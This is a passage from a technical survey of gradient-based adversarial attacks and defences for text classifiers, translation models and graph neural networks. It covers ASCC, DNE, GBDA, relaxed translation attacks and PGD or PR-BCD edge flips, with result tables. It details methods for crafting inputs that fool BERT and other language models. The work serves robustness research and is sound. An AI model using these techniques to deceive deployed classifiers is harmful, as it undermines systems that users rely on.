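| | Gradient, combination | 61.7 (0.03) | 68.3 (0.08) | 72.8 (0.3) | 82.5 (3.6) |
| | Gradient, greedy | 61.7 (0.03) | 65.3 (0.03) | 70.3 (0.03) | 80.5 (0.04) |
| | PCAA | 72.1 (3.3) | 79.3 (2.8) | 86.1 (3.2) | 92.9 (3.0) |

PCAA's advantage is clearest with many categories and several changes. On the intrusion data with five changes, it succeeded more often than greedy search and took about a third of the time. With two changes on the same data, combination search did slightly better than PCAA but took almost 150 times as long. On the gene data, combination search matched PCAA to within half a percentage point for up to three changes, and was two to four times faster. Gradient-guided greedy search was always the fastest, and an attacker with little computing time might prefer it despite its lower success rate.

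When only one change is allowed, combination search tests every permitted edit, so PCAA should hardly be able to beat it, but PCAA led by five points on the news articles. Part of this gap may come from how success is defined. Combination search returns the edit with the highest loss, which doesn't always change the label when there are more than two classes, while PCAA has 100 chances to find one that does. A difference in the permitted edits could also explain the gap.

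### Adversarial training with PCAA

PCAA can attack many inputs in parallel, which makes it practical for adversarial training. In PAdvT, Xu and colleagues' version, each training step runs PCAA on a batch of inputs, draws real adversarial examples from the resulting distributions, and updates the model to lower its loss on them. PAdvT raises $\lambda$ when the distributions exceed the limit $\zeta$ and lowers it otherwise. Training starts from a network that is already robust, so some of the final robustness may not come from PAdvT.

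They also adapted TRADES, an image defence that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for differences between the model's outputs on the original and changed inputs. The table gives error rates in percent for a character-level network on news articles and a recurrent network on film reviews, where the attacker could replace words only with listed synonyms.

| Data | Training | No attack | PCAA | Combination search |
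|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Ordinary | 8.7 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| | HotFlip edits | 14.0 | 63.5 | 64.3 |
| | PAdvT | 14.6 | 49.5 | 50.7 |
| | TRADES with PCAA | 14.3 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
| Reviews | Ordinary | 15.5 | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| | HotFlip edits | 17.4 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| | $\ell_2$ ball around embeddings | 32.5 | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| | ASCC | 17.8 | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| | PAdvT | 18.6 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

PAdvT made both networks much more robust than training on HotFlip edits did. Combination search still found more errors than PCAA did in every row, so testing with PCAA alone would overstate the robustness of these models, including those trained with it.

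ASCC trains on the worst weighted averages of synonym embeddings, which is the averaged-input relaxation. It did slightly better than PAdvT on most measures, although its training inputs need not correspond to any text. A relaxation gap is less harmful in training than in an attack because the convex hull of the synonym embeddings contains every permitted synonym. A model with a low loss on the whole hull therefore also has a low loss on the real substitutions. However, some of the training may be wasted on mixtures that no attacker could submit.

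ASCC relies on synonyms having nearby embeddings, while PAdvT needs only a list of permitted categories and so also applies to data without meaningful embeddings. Substitutions from the list must still preserve the true label. Xu and colleagues state that their replacements keep the meaning of a review, but in one of their examples the permitted replacements for "good" include "bad".

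## Text: embedding perturbations and relaxed tokens

A text classifier turns each word into a vector, called an embedding, and computes its output from these vectors. If an attacker may replace a word with any of eight synonyms, the classifier can receive any of nine vectors at that position. Gradient methods need a continuous region that contains all nine, and any such region also contains vectors that belong to no permitted word. The shape of the region determines how much of this extra space it includes.

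### Ball, box and hull

Researchers have used three shapes:

- An $\ell_2$ ball contains every vector within a fixed distance of the original embedding. Miyato and colleagues put one ball around the embeddings of the whole text, so all the words share a budget. Later versions give each word its own ball.
- A box lets each coordinate range from its lowest to its highest value among the word and its synonyms.
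- The convex hull contains every weighted average of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms.

The embeddings from the HotFlip example show the difference. "Good" is at $(1.0, 0.5)$, and its permitted synonyms "fine", "decent" and "great" are at $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(1.3, 0.4)$. Suppose two words with other meanings lie nearby, "bad" at $(0.9, 0.1)$ and "dull" at $(0.3, 0.55)$. The ball in the table is just large enough to reach "decent".

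| Region | Area | Contains "bad" | Contains "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.81 around "good" | 2.04 | yes | yes |
| Box | 0.22 | no | yes |
| Convex hull | 0.11 | no | no |

The hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the permitted words. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) chose it in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* because they wanted a region that includes every permitted substitution, excludes as much else as possible and suits gradient methods. Its advantage over the box grows with the number of embedding dimensions, because the hull of nine words has at most eight dimensions, while the box usually extends along every coordinate. The box is still useful for certificates because it is easy to track through the layers of a network.

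Perturbing an embedding within the hull is equivalent to relaxing the choice of word. If a relaxed one-hot vector $p_i$ puts weight only on permitted words, multiplying it by the embedding matrix $E$ produces the averaged embedding $\bar e_i = p_i E$. Equal weights on "good" and "fine", for example, give $(0.9, 0.55)$. Such vectors produce every point of the hull and no others, so an attacker can optimise the weights without computing a projection onto the hull.

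### Training against each region

Dong and colleagues built a training method on the hull and called it ASCC, short for adversarial sparse convex combination. For each training text, it looks for the weights that change the model's output most, and then updates the model to reduce that change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(f(x), y) + \max_p \left( \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(\bar e)\big) - \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) \right) \right]$$

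The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the output probabilities differ between the original text and the averaged embeddings $\bar e$. The last term is an entropy penalty that pushes the weights towards single words. A softmax keeps the weights on the simplex. The search takes ten gradient steps.

The table shows percentage accuracy on film reviews from the IMDB dataset. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and the CNN is a convolutional network. The genetic attack evolves a population of 60 altered reviews over 40 generations, while PWWS ranks the words by importance and replaces them greedily. Both attacks use the same list of synonyms.

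| Training | LSTM: no attack | LSTM: genetic | LSTM: PWWS | CNN: no attack | CNN: genetic | CNN: PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| HotFlip replacements | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Hull (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

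On the LSTM under the genetic attack, accuracy rises from 1.0% without a defence to 20.1% with the ball, 64.7% with the box and 79.0% with the hull. These figures date from 2021 and describe small networks that transformers have largely replaced, so the ranking of the defences is more informative than the exact accuracies. Part of that ranking held up in the 2023 comparison by Xu and colleagues, where ASCC was again far ahead of the ball under other attacks.

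The rows differ in more than the shape of the region. The box model was trained on bounds on its worst-case loss instead of on attacks. Such bounds can be far above the true worst-case loss, which may explain the model's low accuracy on unaltered reviews. The ball may also have been too small. Dong and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 1 after normalising the embeddings. If they normalised them as Miyato and colleagues did, giving every coordinate a variance of 1, two unrelated words with embeddings of 256 numbers would typically be about 23 apart. A ball of radius 1 might then contain none of the synonyms. A larger ball would include them, but it would also include unrelated words.

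Much of ASCC's robustness comes from the embeddings rather than the rest of the network. Dong and colleagues froze ASCC's learned word vectors and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. It kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with GloVe vectors, a standard set. A likely reason is that ASCC pulls synonyms closer together, so an attacker gains less by swapping them. The gradient at a weighted average updates the embeddings of all the words in the average, whereas training on a ball updates only the embedding of the original word.

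In the extreme case, a defender could give all linked synonyms the same vector, so that no permitted substitution changes the output. Dong and colleagues tried this, and accuracy was 71.3% both with and without an attack. The method loses accuracy because synonyms form chains, and words at the two ends of a chain get the same vector even when they don't mean the same thing.

They also varied the weight $\alpha$ of the entropy penalty, using the CNN:

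| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | No attack | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 61.6 |
| 5 | 81.9 | 76.8 | 71.7 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 78.2 | 75.7 |
| 15 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 78.3 |

Without the penalty, the search can use the whole hull, so the strongest attack available to it is at least as strong as with the penalty. But the model trained this way was less robust to real substitutions, especially under PWWS. Training on mixtures that no attacker can submit seems to use up capacity that the model needs for real words. Too large a penalty leaves the search little freedom to move between words, and Dong and colleagues suggest that it then fails to find strong perturbations. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the penalty improved accuracy under attack by at most three percentage points.

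ASCC also works on BERT. It raised accuracy on the reviews under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### Sampling from the hull

A year before ASCC, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained on points in the hull in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. Their method, DNE, draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A parameter sets how close the draws are to real words. A value near zero puts almost all the weight on one word, while a very large value brings the draws close to a plain average. From each random point, DNE takes gradient steps to increase the loss and trains the model on every point along the way.

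DNE also uses randomness at test time. It replaces each input word with a random mixture of the word and its synonyms, does this 16 times, and combines the predictions. This causes a problem when the input has already been attacked. If the attacker has replaced "good" with "fine", the defence mixes "fine" with its synonyms, which may include "delicate", a word that nobody would substitute for "good". Zhou and colleagues therefore extended the training hull to synonyms of synonyms, with smaller weights.

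This extension mattered more than any other part of the method. On IMDB, DNE kept 75.4% accuracy under the genetic attack. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the extension, to 40.8% without the gradient steps, and to 66.0% when the model made one random prediction instead of 16. Replacing words with random synonyms, in training and at test time, barely protected the LSTM, which kept 8.1% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for DNE.

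The genetic attack is weaker when a language model first removes synonyms that don't fit the context, which rules out 65% of the candidates on average. An LSTM that Zhou and colleagues trained on adversarial word replacements kept 56.6% accuracy under the filtered attack but only 32.0% under the unfiltered one. Dong and colleagues used the filtered version, so their genetic results come from the weaker attack.

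Under the filtered attack, DNE's LSTM had 80.5% accuracy, against 79.0% for ASCC. On unaltered reviews, it had 88.2% against 82.5%. Dong and colleagues didn't include DNE in their comparison, and the two papers used different networks, so the small gap under attack means little. DNE's random predictions may also have helped it by giving the attacker noisy scores, which make useful edits harder to identify. An attacker could average several runs before comparing edits, as Athalye and colleagues did against random image defences.

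### Why most perturbed embeddings are not text

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens occupies 30,000 isolated points in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, and a gradient step from one point almost never lands on another. The perturbed vectors are usually converted back to text by nearest-neighbour decoding, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. But if a step is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token, decoding returns the original token.

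A longer step can leave the neighbourhood of the original token, but it usually doesn't point towards another word. If 10,000 words lay in random directions from the current one in a 256-dimensional space, the word best aligned with the gradient would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.24 with it. To first order, moving towards that word would raise the loss about a quarter as much as an equally long step along the gradient. Real embeddings aren't arranged at random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

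Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, tested decoding on a modern language model, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They took one PGD step on the embeddings, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 for the whole text, and decoded each vector to the token with the highest cosine similarity. On all six tasks, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines, decoding returned the original token at every position. Every other token's cosine similarity was at least 0.07 below the original's.

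The perturbations in this test were small. A single normalised step should have a length of exactly 0.1, but the reported average lengths are between 0.04 and 0.06, and the change per token was below 0.01. Larger budgets or more steps could well change some tokens. Liu and colleagues also caution against reading the decoded text as a substitution attack, since they used it only to describe the perturbations. Perturbations of this general kind can still do a lot of damage in the embedding space. In another of their experiments, PGD on the embeddings cut a model's average score over the six tasks from 53.2 to 32.3, though an attacker who could only type text could not have submitted those inputs.

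Such perturbations can still be useful in training. Liu and colleagues used them to help a model learn several tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Miyato and colleagues, also aiming to improve training, took a single $\ell_2$ gradient step on the embeddings of the whole text. They normalised the embeddings first, because otherwise the model could make any fixed budget harmless by learning embeddings with very large values. A budget of 5 worked well on IMDB. Spread evenly over a review of average length, 239 words, this moves each word by about 0.32, a small fraction of the typical distance of 23 between unrelated words.

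A second version, virtual adversarial training, looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's output probabilities, without using the correct label. It can therefore also learn from unlabeled reviews. On IMDB, it reduced the error rate on unaltered reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%.

Miyato and colleagues also replaced the perturbations with random noise of comparable size, and every adversarial version did better than every random one. As with images, the effects of random changes on the loss mostly cancel out. To first order, for a 239-word review with 256 numbers per word, noise typically changes the loss by about 0.4% as much as an adversarial step of equal length.

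The gain in accuracy is evidence that the perturbations smooth the model in a useful way, but it does not show that the model is robust to word substitutions. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, training on perturbations in the ball gave little such robustness. A method counts as an attack only if it produces text that fools the model.

### GBDA: from soft tokens to text

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) used relaxed tokens to build such an attack, called GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack). ASCC and DNE restrict the weights to a list of synonyms, whereas GBDA allows any token in the vocabulary at every position and uses penalties to keep the text readable and close to the original.

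GBDA stores a score for every token at every position and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and all others with 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, it therefore starts with a probability of 84% or 99%, so the search begins near the original text. In each of 100 rounds, the attack draws ten soft versions of the text with Gumbel-softmax and takes a gradient step on the scores to reduce

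$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[ \ell_{\text{margin}}(\tilde p E) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde p) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \big(1 - R(x, \tilde p)\big) \right]$$

The first term is an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss.

The second term measures fluency. A language model predicts each token from the soft tokens before it, and the term is large when the attack puts weight on tokens that this model considers unlikely:

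$$\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde p) = -\sum_i \sum_v \tilde p_{iv} \ln q(v \mid \tilde p_1, \dots, \tilde p_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the language model's probability for the next token. When Guo and colleagues left this term out, the attack still changed labels, but its texts contained meaningless word fragments.

The third term uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. A language model computes a vector for each token that depends on its context. BERTScore finds, for each original token, the most similar vector in the new text, and averages these similarities with more weight on rare words:

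$$R(x, x') = \sum_i w_i \max_j \; v_i \cdot v'_j$$

For a text of two tokens with weights 0.2 and 0.8 and best similarities of 1.0 and 0.6, the score is 0.68 and the penalty is 0.32, which is then multiplied by $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$.

All the models involved must share a vocabulary, because the same soft weights multiply each model's embedding matrix. To attack BERT, Guo and colleagues had to train a new language model with BERT's tokenizer.

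After the optimisation, GBDA draws up to 100 actual texts from the probabilities and stops at the first that fools the classifier. The chosen tokens can change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. For example, the attack may choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed in this way. Guo and colleagues computed all their results after this conversion, so the classifier received input that a user could type.

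They also used GBDA as a transfer attack. They optimised on a GPT-2 classifier for the same task, then tried up to 1,000 of the resulting texts on BERT. This attack needs only the labels BERT predicts, while BERT-Attack and TextFooler, which search for word replacements, also need its output scores. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Data | No attack | GBDA on BERT | GBDA from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
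|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (AG News) | 95.1 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 13.6 |

Gradient attacks therefore work well on text classifiers when they optimize over a relaxation and then sample real texts at the end. The transfer attack also needed fewer queries than BERT-Attack, 107 per news article compared with 213, although this count excludes the computation on GPT-2. On Yelp it even beat the direct attack, but it could try ten times as many texts, and its texts were less similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 instead of 0.92.

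It is less certain that these texts keep their true labels. Guo and colleagues point out that adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, yet one of their examples replaces "no" with "varying". The classifier had to judge whether a claim contradicts a given sentence about pesticide limits. The original claim was that no limit exists, and the altered one says that the limit varies. The classifier changed its answer from "contradiction" to "entailment", which may be correct for the altered claim. In a news story about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the attack replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona". A high similarity score doesn't rule out such changes, so some of the attacks counted as successes may be cases where the true label changed and the classifier was right.

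GBDA can only replace tokens, so the altered text has as many tokens as the original until the tokenizer runs again. It also stores far more numbers than it needs. For a 200-token text and a 30,000-token vocabulary, it optimises six million scores, usually to change a handful of tokens.

### Translation models

The same approach works when the output is a sentence instead of a label. Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023), in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, replaced the margin loss with the translation model's own training loss, which measures how unlikely the correct translation is. The attack raises this loss while a similarity term keeps the altered source sentence close to the original, and it uses no fluency term. The original and altered sentences have the same number of tokens, so the similarity term compares them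 position by position instead of searching for the best match.

The attack draws 100 real sentences from the optimised probabilities and keeps the one with the worst translation. The attack counts as successful if the BLEU score falls by more than half. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The two baselines are kNN, which replaces important tokens with their nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and Seq2Sick, which optimises in the embedding space and projects back to real tokens. The table shows percentage success rates on 1,000 news sentences.

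| Model and languages | kNN | Seq2Sick | Relaxed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, English to French | 36.2 | 28.1 | 71.8 |
| Marian, English to German | 39.3 | 37.3 | 72.6 |
| mBART50, English to French | 31.2 | 27.0 | 65.2 |
| mBART50, English to German | 36.7 | 33.5 | 66.5 |

The relaxed attack changed 9–13% of the tokens, fewer than either baseline. On the English-to-French Marian model, it took about eight seconds per sentence, compared with 39 for Seq2Sick and 1.5 for kNN. Both baselines work closely with the embeddings. Their low success rates are consistent with the geometry described above, since the nearest real token is often a poor substitute for the vector the optimiser found.

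The success rates probably overstate how badly the translations failed. In one example, the attack changed a "working group" on migration into "working Players". The German output wrongly left the group's whole name in English, but even a perfect translation of the altered sentence would differ from the reference, which translates the original. A few wrong words can also lower BLEU sharply, because each one breaks several phrases. The average BLEU score fell by 59–78%, while chrF, a similar measure based on short strings of characters, fell by only 21–26%.

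Against chat models, relaxed attacks were at first weaker than discrete search, but Geisler and colleagues reported competitive results in 2024.

### The geometry of soft tokens

GBDA balances two models against each other, because it tries to change the classifier's output a lot and the similarity model's output very little. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, work out how far this is possible for small changes. Let $u$ be a small change to the token scores. To first order, it moves the classifier's internal representation by $J_M u$ and the embedding of a reference model, which stands in for meaning, by $J_P u$. The matrices $J_M$ and $J_P$ hold the derivatives. The attacker's greatest leverage is

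$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{\lVert J_M u \rVert_2^2}{\lVert J_P u \rVert_2^2}$$

Suppose a unit step in one direction moves the classifier's representation by 3 and the reference embedding by 1, while a unit step in a second direction moves them by 2 and 0.5. If the movements in the two directions are at right angles in both models, the leverage is 9 in the first direction and 16 in the second. The second direction is more useful to the attacker, although it moves the classifier's representation less per step.

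A large movement changes the label only if it goes towards the decision boundary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore define a second quantity, $\Sigma_w$, that counts only movement in that direction. For a representation at distance $\gamma$ from the boundary, the linear estimate of the budget needed to change the label is $\gamma / \sqrt{\Sigma_w}$. In the example, suppose only the first direction leads to the boundary, at a distance of 0.6. Then $\Sigma_w$ is 9 and the estimated budget is 0.2. An estimate based on $\lambda^*$ would give 0.15, which is too low.

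They measured both quantities for FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial news, with a Sentence-BERT model as the reference. They kept the 190 of 200 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly. Each original token started with 99.994% of the weight at its position, and the perturbations combined 32 random directions in the space of scores. The median ratio of $\lambda^*$ to $\Sigma_w$ was about 112. In terms of distance, the largest possible movement was therefore about eleven times the largest movement towards the boundary. An attack that only pushes the representation as far as possible would waste most of its budget against this classifier.

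The linear estimates held only for very small changes. With the weights so close to one-hot vectors, the softmax hardly responds to the scores, so the test of linearity used a softer starting point with 42% of the weight on each original token. The estimates matched the real movement up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the real movement was smaller than estimated, because averaged embeddings can't leave the convex hull of the vocabulary. A separate test with generated paraphrases found no usable ones at a budget below about 0.25, roughly eight times the range where the linear estimates held. That range was also measured from a mixture in which other tokens held most of the weight.

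Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari never turned their soft tokens back into text, so the 190-sentence experiment describes the relaxed model and doesn't measure attacks on the real one. Random directions also mix in arbitrary tokens, while a good paraphrase uses a few related ones. When the researchers computed the required budget from generated paraphrases instead, it predicted which sentences were easy to attack. Its rank correlation with the smallest change that altered the label was 0.58. It also distinguished sentences that had a successful paraphrase within the median budget from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The required budget was always an underestimate, so it is useful for ranking sentences by vulnerability but not for certifying them.

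### Searching the latent space of a text generator

An attacker can also avoid unrealisable embeddings by perturbing a vector that a generator then turns into text. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a sentence into a single latent vector and reconstructs the sentence from it. If the attacker perturbs this vector before decoding it, the output is always a sequence of real tokens and can differ from the original sentence in length and word order.

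*SPARTA* (2025) uses this approach to find paraphrases that mislead reasoning segmentation models, which mark the part of an image that a text refers to. Its black-box search needs no gradients from the target model. For a white-box comparison, it adapts GBDA, keeping the fluency and similarity terms but replacing the classification loss with one that measures errors in the marked region. Decoding always produces a text to submit, but nearby latent vectors can decode to sentences with different meanings, so the attack needs a separate check on meaning.

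Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, can be used for attacks in a similar way. Most of this work has been on images. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found eighteen papers on diffusion-based attacks against image classifiers and four on attacks against text or language models.

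## Graphs: relaxed edges and perturbed features

A graph is easier to relax than a sentence, because each possible edge needs only one number between 0 and 1. A graph convolutional network (GCN) can also take fractional edges directly as input. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used this to run PGD on the edges of a graph.

### PGD on edge flips

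The attack has a variable $S_{ij}$ for every pair of nodes. It is 1 if the attacker flips the pair, which adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one, and 0 otherwise. The altered adjacency matrix is

$$A' = A + C \circ S$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. $C_{ij}$ is $+1$ where the graph has no edge, $-1$ where it has one, and 0 on the diagonal. A relaxed value of 0.3 therefore gives a missing edge a weight of 0.3 and cuts an existing edge to 0.7. Because the edges have no direction, a graph of $N$ nodes needs only $N(N-1)/2$ variables, which form a vector $s$. The attack works as follows:

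1. Compute the gradient of the total loss over the attacked nodes with respect to $s$, and take a step.
2. Project $s$ back to the set where every entry lies between 0 and 1 and the entries add up to at most the budget $\Delta$.
3. Repeat both steps, 200 times in the experiments.
4. Treat each entry as the probability of a flip, draw 20 sets of flips, and keep the most damaging one that stays within the budget.

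The projection first clips every entry to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is still above $\Delta$, it goes back to the unclipped entries, subtracts the same number $\mu$ from each, and clips again. The right $\mu$ makes the total exactly $\Delta$. Bisection finds it by halving an interval that must contain it. For example, take the entries $(0.9, 0.7, 0.3)$ and a budget of 1. At $\mu = -0.7$ every entry would be 1 after clipping, and at $\mu = 0.9$ every entry would be 0, so the search starts halfway between them:

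| $\mu$ | Entries after subtracting and clipping | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $(0.8, 0.6, 0.2)$ | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ | 1.0 |

The search rarely hits the exact value this quickly, but here 21 halvings are enough to find $\mu$ to within a millionth. Each halving takes one pass through the variables and requires no sorting.

The projected entries satisfy the budget only on average. Drawing from $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ makes both flips 24% of the time, which exceeds the budget of one, and makes neither flip 24% of the time. For any whole-number budget, each draw has at most a 50% chance of exceeding it, so the chance that all 20 do is less than one in a million. The network also receives the fractional matrix during the search, so the attack can have a relaxation gap, and only the loss on the final draws measures its success.

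Xu and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora and Citeseer, two networks of scientific papers linked by citations. The attacker could add or remove edges, with the total number of changes limited to 5% of the original number of edges. The table gives the percentage of test papers that the GCN misclassified.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
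| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, margin loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

DICE deletes edges within a class and adds edges between classes, without using gradients. The greedy attack flips the node pairs with the highest gradient scores. PGD did more damage than either.

They also used PGD for adversarial training. Each of 1,000 training iterations ran 20 PGD steps and then updated the network on the resulting fractional graph, much as ASCC trains text classifiers on averaged embeddings. They widened the hidden layer from 16 to 32 units to give the network more capacity. On Cora, the error rate under a 5% attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0%, and on Citeseer from 36.0% to 32.2%. The error rate without an attack hardly changed. The next table shows error rates on Cora for several training and attack budgets.

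| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 5% | 27.9 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 32.7 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

The protection is specific to the training budget. The network trained at 5% had almost no advantage against a 10% attack, and the one trained at 20% had little advantage against a 5% attack, even though a 20% budget allows every change that a 5% budget does. This may be because training and testing use the same graph, so each network adapted to the particular flips that PGD finds there at its training budget.

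### Scaling to millions of nodes

Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, but the attack needs 3.67 million variables, one for each pair of nodes. This count grows with the square of the number of nodes. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) estimate that such an attack on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, needs about 20 gigabytes of memory. For Papers100M, with 111 million nodes, the full adjacency matrix alone would need 49 petabytes.

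Their attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a small random selection of pairs at a time. It relies on the budget being small, which leaves nearly all the variables at 0 in the final answer.

1. Pick $b$ pairs at random and give each a flip value of 0.
2. Take a gradient step on these $b$ values and project them onto the budget, as in the full attack.
3. Keep the pairs with positive values and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the values are positive, drop the smallest, so that half of the block is always new.
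4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, refine the remaining values, and draw real flips from them.

Memory grows with $b$ instead of $N^2$. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes an attack of this kind on a graph of 169,000 papers. With blocks of one million pairs and 200 rounds of replacement, the attack can examine at most 1.4% of the graph's roughly 14 billion pairs. An attacker doesn't need the best edges, because many different edges can do the damage.

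On large graphs, the choice of loss also matters more than it does for single images. All the nodes share one budget, and the attacker has to decide which nodes to spend it on. Cross-entropy is a poor guide because it keeps rising on nodes that the network already gets wrong. Geisler and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent of the margin instead:

$$L = \tanh\left(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\right)$$

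Here $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class. For a problem with two classes, the table compares how fast each loss rises as the correct class's logit falls relative to the other logit.

| Node | Lead of the correct logit | Slope, cross-entropy | Slope, tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already wrong | −3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Barely right | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Safely right | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

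When an attack maximizes cross-entropy, the gradient is largest for nodes that are already misclassified, where further changes gain nothing. Maximizing the tanh margin instead concentrates the attack on the nodes closest to changing their labels.

With this loss, PR-BCD was about as strong as PGD run on all node pairs. On a version of Cora with a budget of 10% of the edges, PGD cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD cut it to 64.5%. Two greedy attacks did slightly better, at 64.1% and 62.2%, using a different loss that ignores nodes the model already misclassifies. PGD's lead over greedy search in the earlier experiments therefore doesn't hold in general, and may have depended partly on the loss.

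The largest graph on which Geisler and colleagues attacked all nodes at once contained 2.4 million products. Changing about 2% of its edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a neural network achieves if it ignores the edges. They also attacked single nodes in Papers100M, using PPRGo, a neural network that replaces repeated message passing with one weighted sum over the most relevant nodes. They derived a formula for how the weights change when the target node gains or loses an edge. With a budget of a quarter of the target's edge count, the attack succeeded on around 90% of nodes and needed less than 11 gigabytes of memory.

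### What a fractional edge does inside a network

A relaxed edge of weight 0.3 is often described as an edge that exists with probability 0.3, but the network doesn't average its outputs over the two possible graphs. It passes a weakened message. In a GCN, the message from $w$ to $v$ has the weight

$$\frac{A_{vw}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}$$

where $d_v$ is 1 plus the total weight of $v$'s edges. Suppose that the target node has one neighbour, and that the attacker considers linking it to another node, which also has one neighbour. All the degree terms $d$ start at 2.

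| Weight of the new edge | Weight of the old neighbour's message | Weight of the new node's message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

A new edge also weakens the old neighbour's message, because it raises the target's degree. The effect isn't proportional to the edge's weight; if it were, it would be 30% of 0.33, or 0.10. So even a single layer can make the relaxed loss differ from the average loss over real graphs.

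Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Everything Perturbed All at Once* that many small edge weights can also make the nodes' vectors too similar to tell apart, because every node receives messages from almost every other. Their attack avoids this by using Gumbel noise to sample a limited number of edges per node before each pass through the network.

### Graph transformers

In a graph transformer, each node can draw on every other node directly, and the network computes how much weight to give each one. Much of the information about edges enters through position encodings, numbers that describe a node's position in the graph or the distance between two nodes. Many of these encodings are defined only when each edge is either fully present or absent. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, developed relaxed versions for five designs: Graphormer,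 SAN, GRIT, GPS and Polynormer.

They require the relaxed model to give the same output as the original on every real graph, to change its output continuously between real graphs, and to use little more time or memory than the original.

| Component | Obstacle | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours (Graphormer) | The model looks up a learned vector for each whole number | A degree of 3.3 gets 70% of the vector for 3 and 30% of the vector for 4 |
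| Shortest path between two nodes (Graphormer) | The model looks up a learned number for each whole distance | An edge of weight $w$ has length $1/w$, and the model interpolates between whole distances |
| Eigenvectors of the Laplacian (SAN, GPS) | Their signs are arbitrary, and nearly equal eigenvalues make the gradient unstable | A linear approximation of how they change with the edges |
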